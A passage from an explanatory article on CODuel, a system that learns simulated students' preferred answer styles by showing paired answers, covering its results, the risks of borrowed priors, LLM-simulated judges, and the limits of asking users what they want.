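The last row is a reference that uses the same information about styles and questions as CODuel, but with weights chosen for each student using the whole session. CODuel achieved 54–57% of the reference's score. Much of CODuel's success came from earlier students. In a test on the development data, showing the two styles with the highest estimated value did about as well as planning ahead. After two dozen choices, a system may learn nearly as much from sensible pairs as from pairs chosen to be informative.

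A prior from other people can also mislead. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, using the prior without checking it raised excess regret by 13% compared with learning about each user separately. Checking the prior removed nearly all of this increase.

The students were all simulated by a language model, which chose for each one based on a profile. Its choices also determined the value of each answer. Two of the researchers judged 204 of the comparisons and agreed on only 69.6%. The model's choices matched one researcher's on 74.0% and the other's on 73.0%, but all three sets of choices were guesses about what someone else would like. CODuel also ranked first when a second model made the choices, so the ranking doesn't depend on using one particular model.

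Regret also doesn't count the time a student spends reading a second answer to every question. It measures what students prefer, which Puech and colleagues note may differ from what helps them learn. A student might always choose the cheat-sheet over guiding questions and remember less a week later.

### What asking cannot reach

A question is useful only if the user can answer it. Li and colleagues point out that users often can't say what they need or explain what was wrong with an answer. If an assistant asked the chemistry teacher whether she prefers long or short answers, she would probably name whichever she wanted that day.

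Wrong replies quickly make a question less useful. If three in ten replies to "Do you want a long summary?" are wrong, its value falls from 1.33 to 0.53, barely more than the value lost by interrupting the user. The calculation also assumes that the user had a preference before the assistant asked, which isn't always true. In one analysis from *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

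Showing two answers helps when a user can recognise a good answer but not describe one. The teacher could pick the short answer while her guests are at the table and the long one when she is preparing a lesson, without knowing why. But to learn this pattern, the system would need some sign of which situation she was in. CODuel assumes a student's weights stay fixed throughout a session, so it could learn the pattern only if the difference showed up in the ratings of her questions.

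Choices also can't reveal a preference for something the system never shows. CODuel can learn which of six styles a student likes best, but a student who would learn most from a short story or a debate never gets to choose one. Asking directly may not help if the student doesn't know whether an unfamiliar kind of lesson would suit them. The assistant would have to try the new style and see how the student responds, which means sometimes showing an answer it predicts the student will like less.
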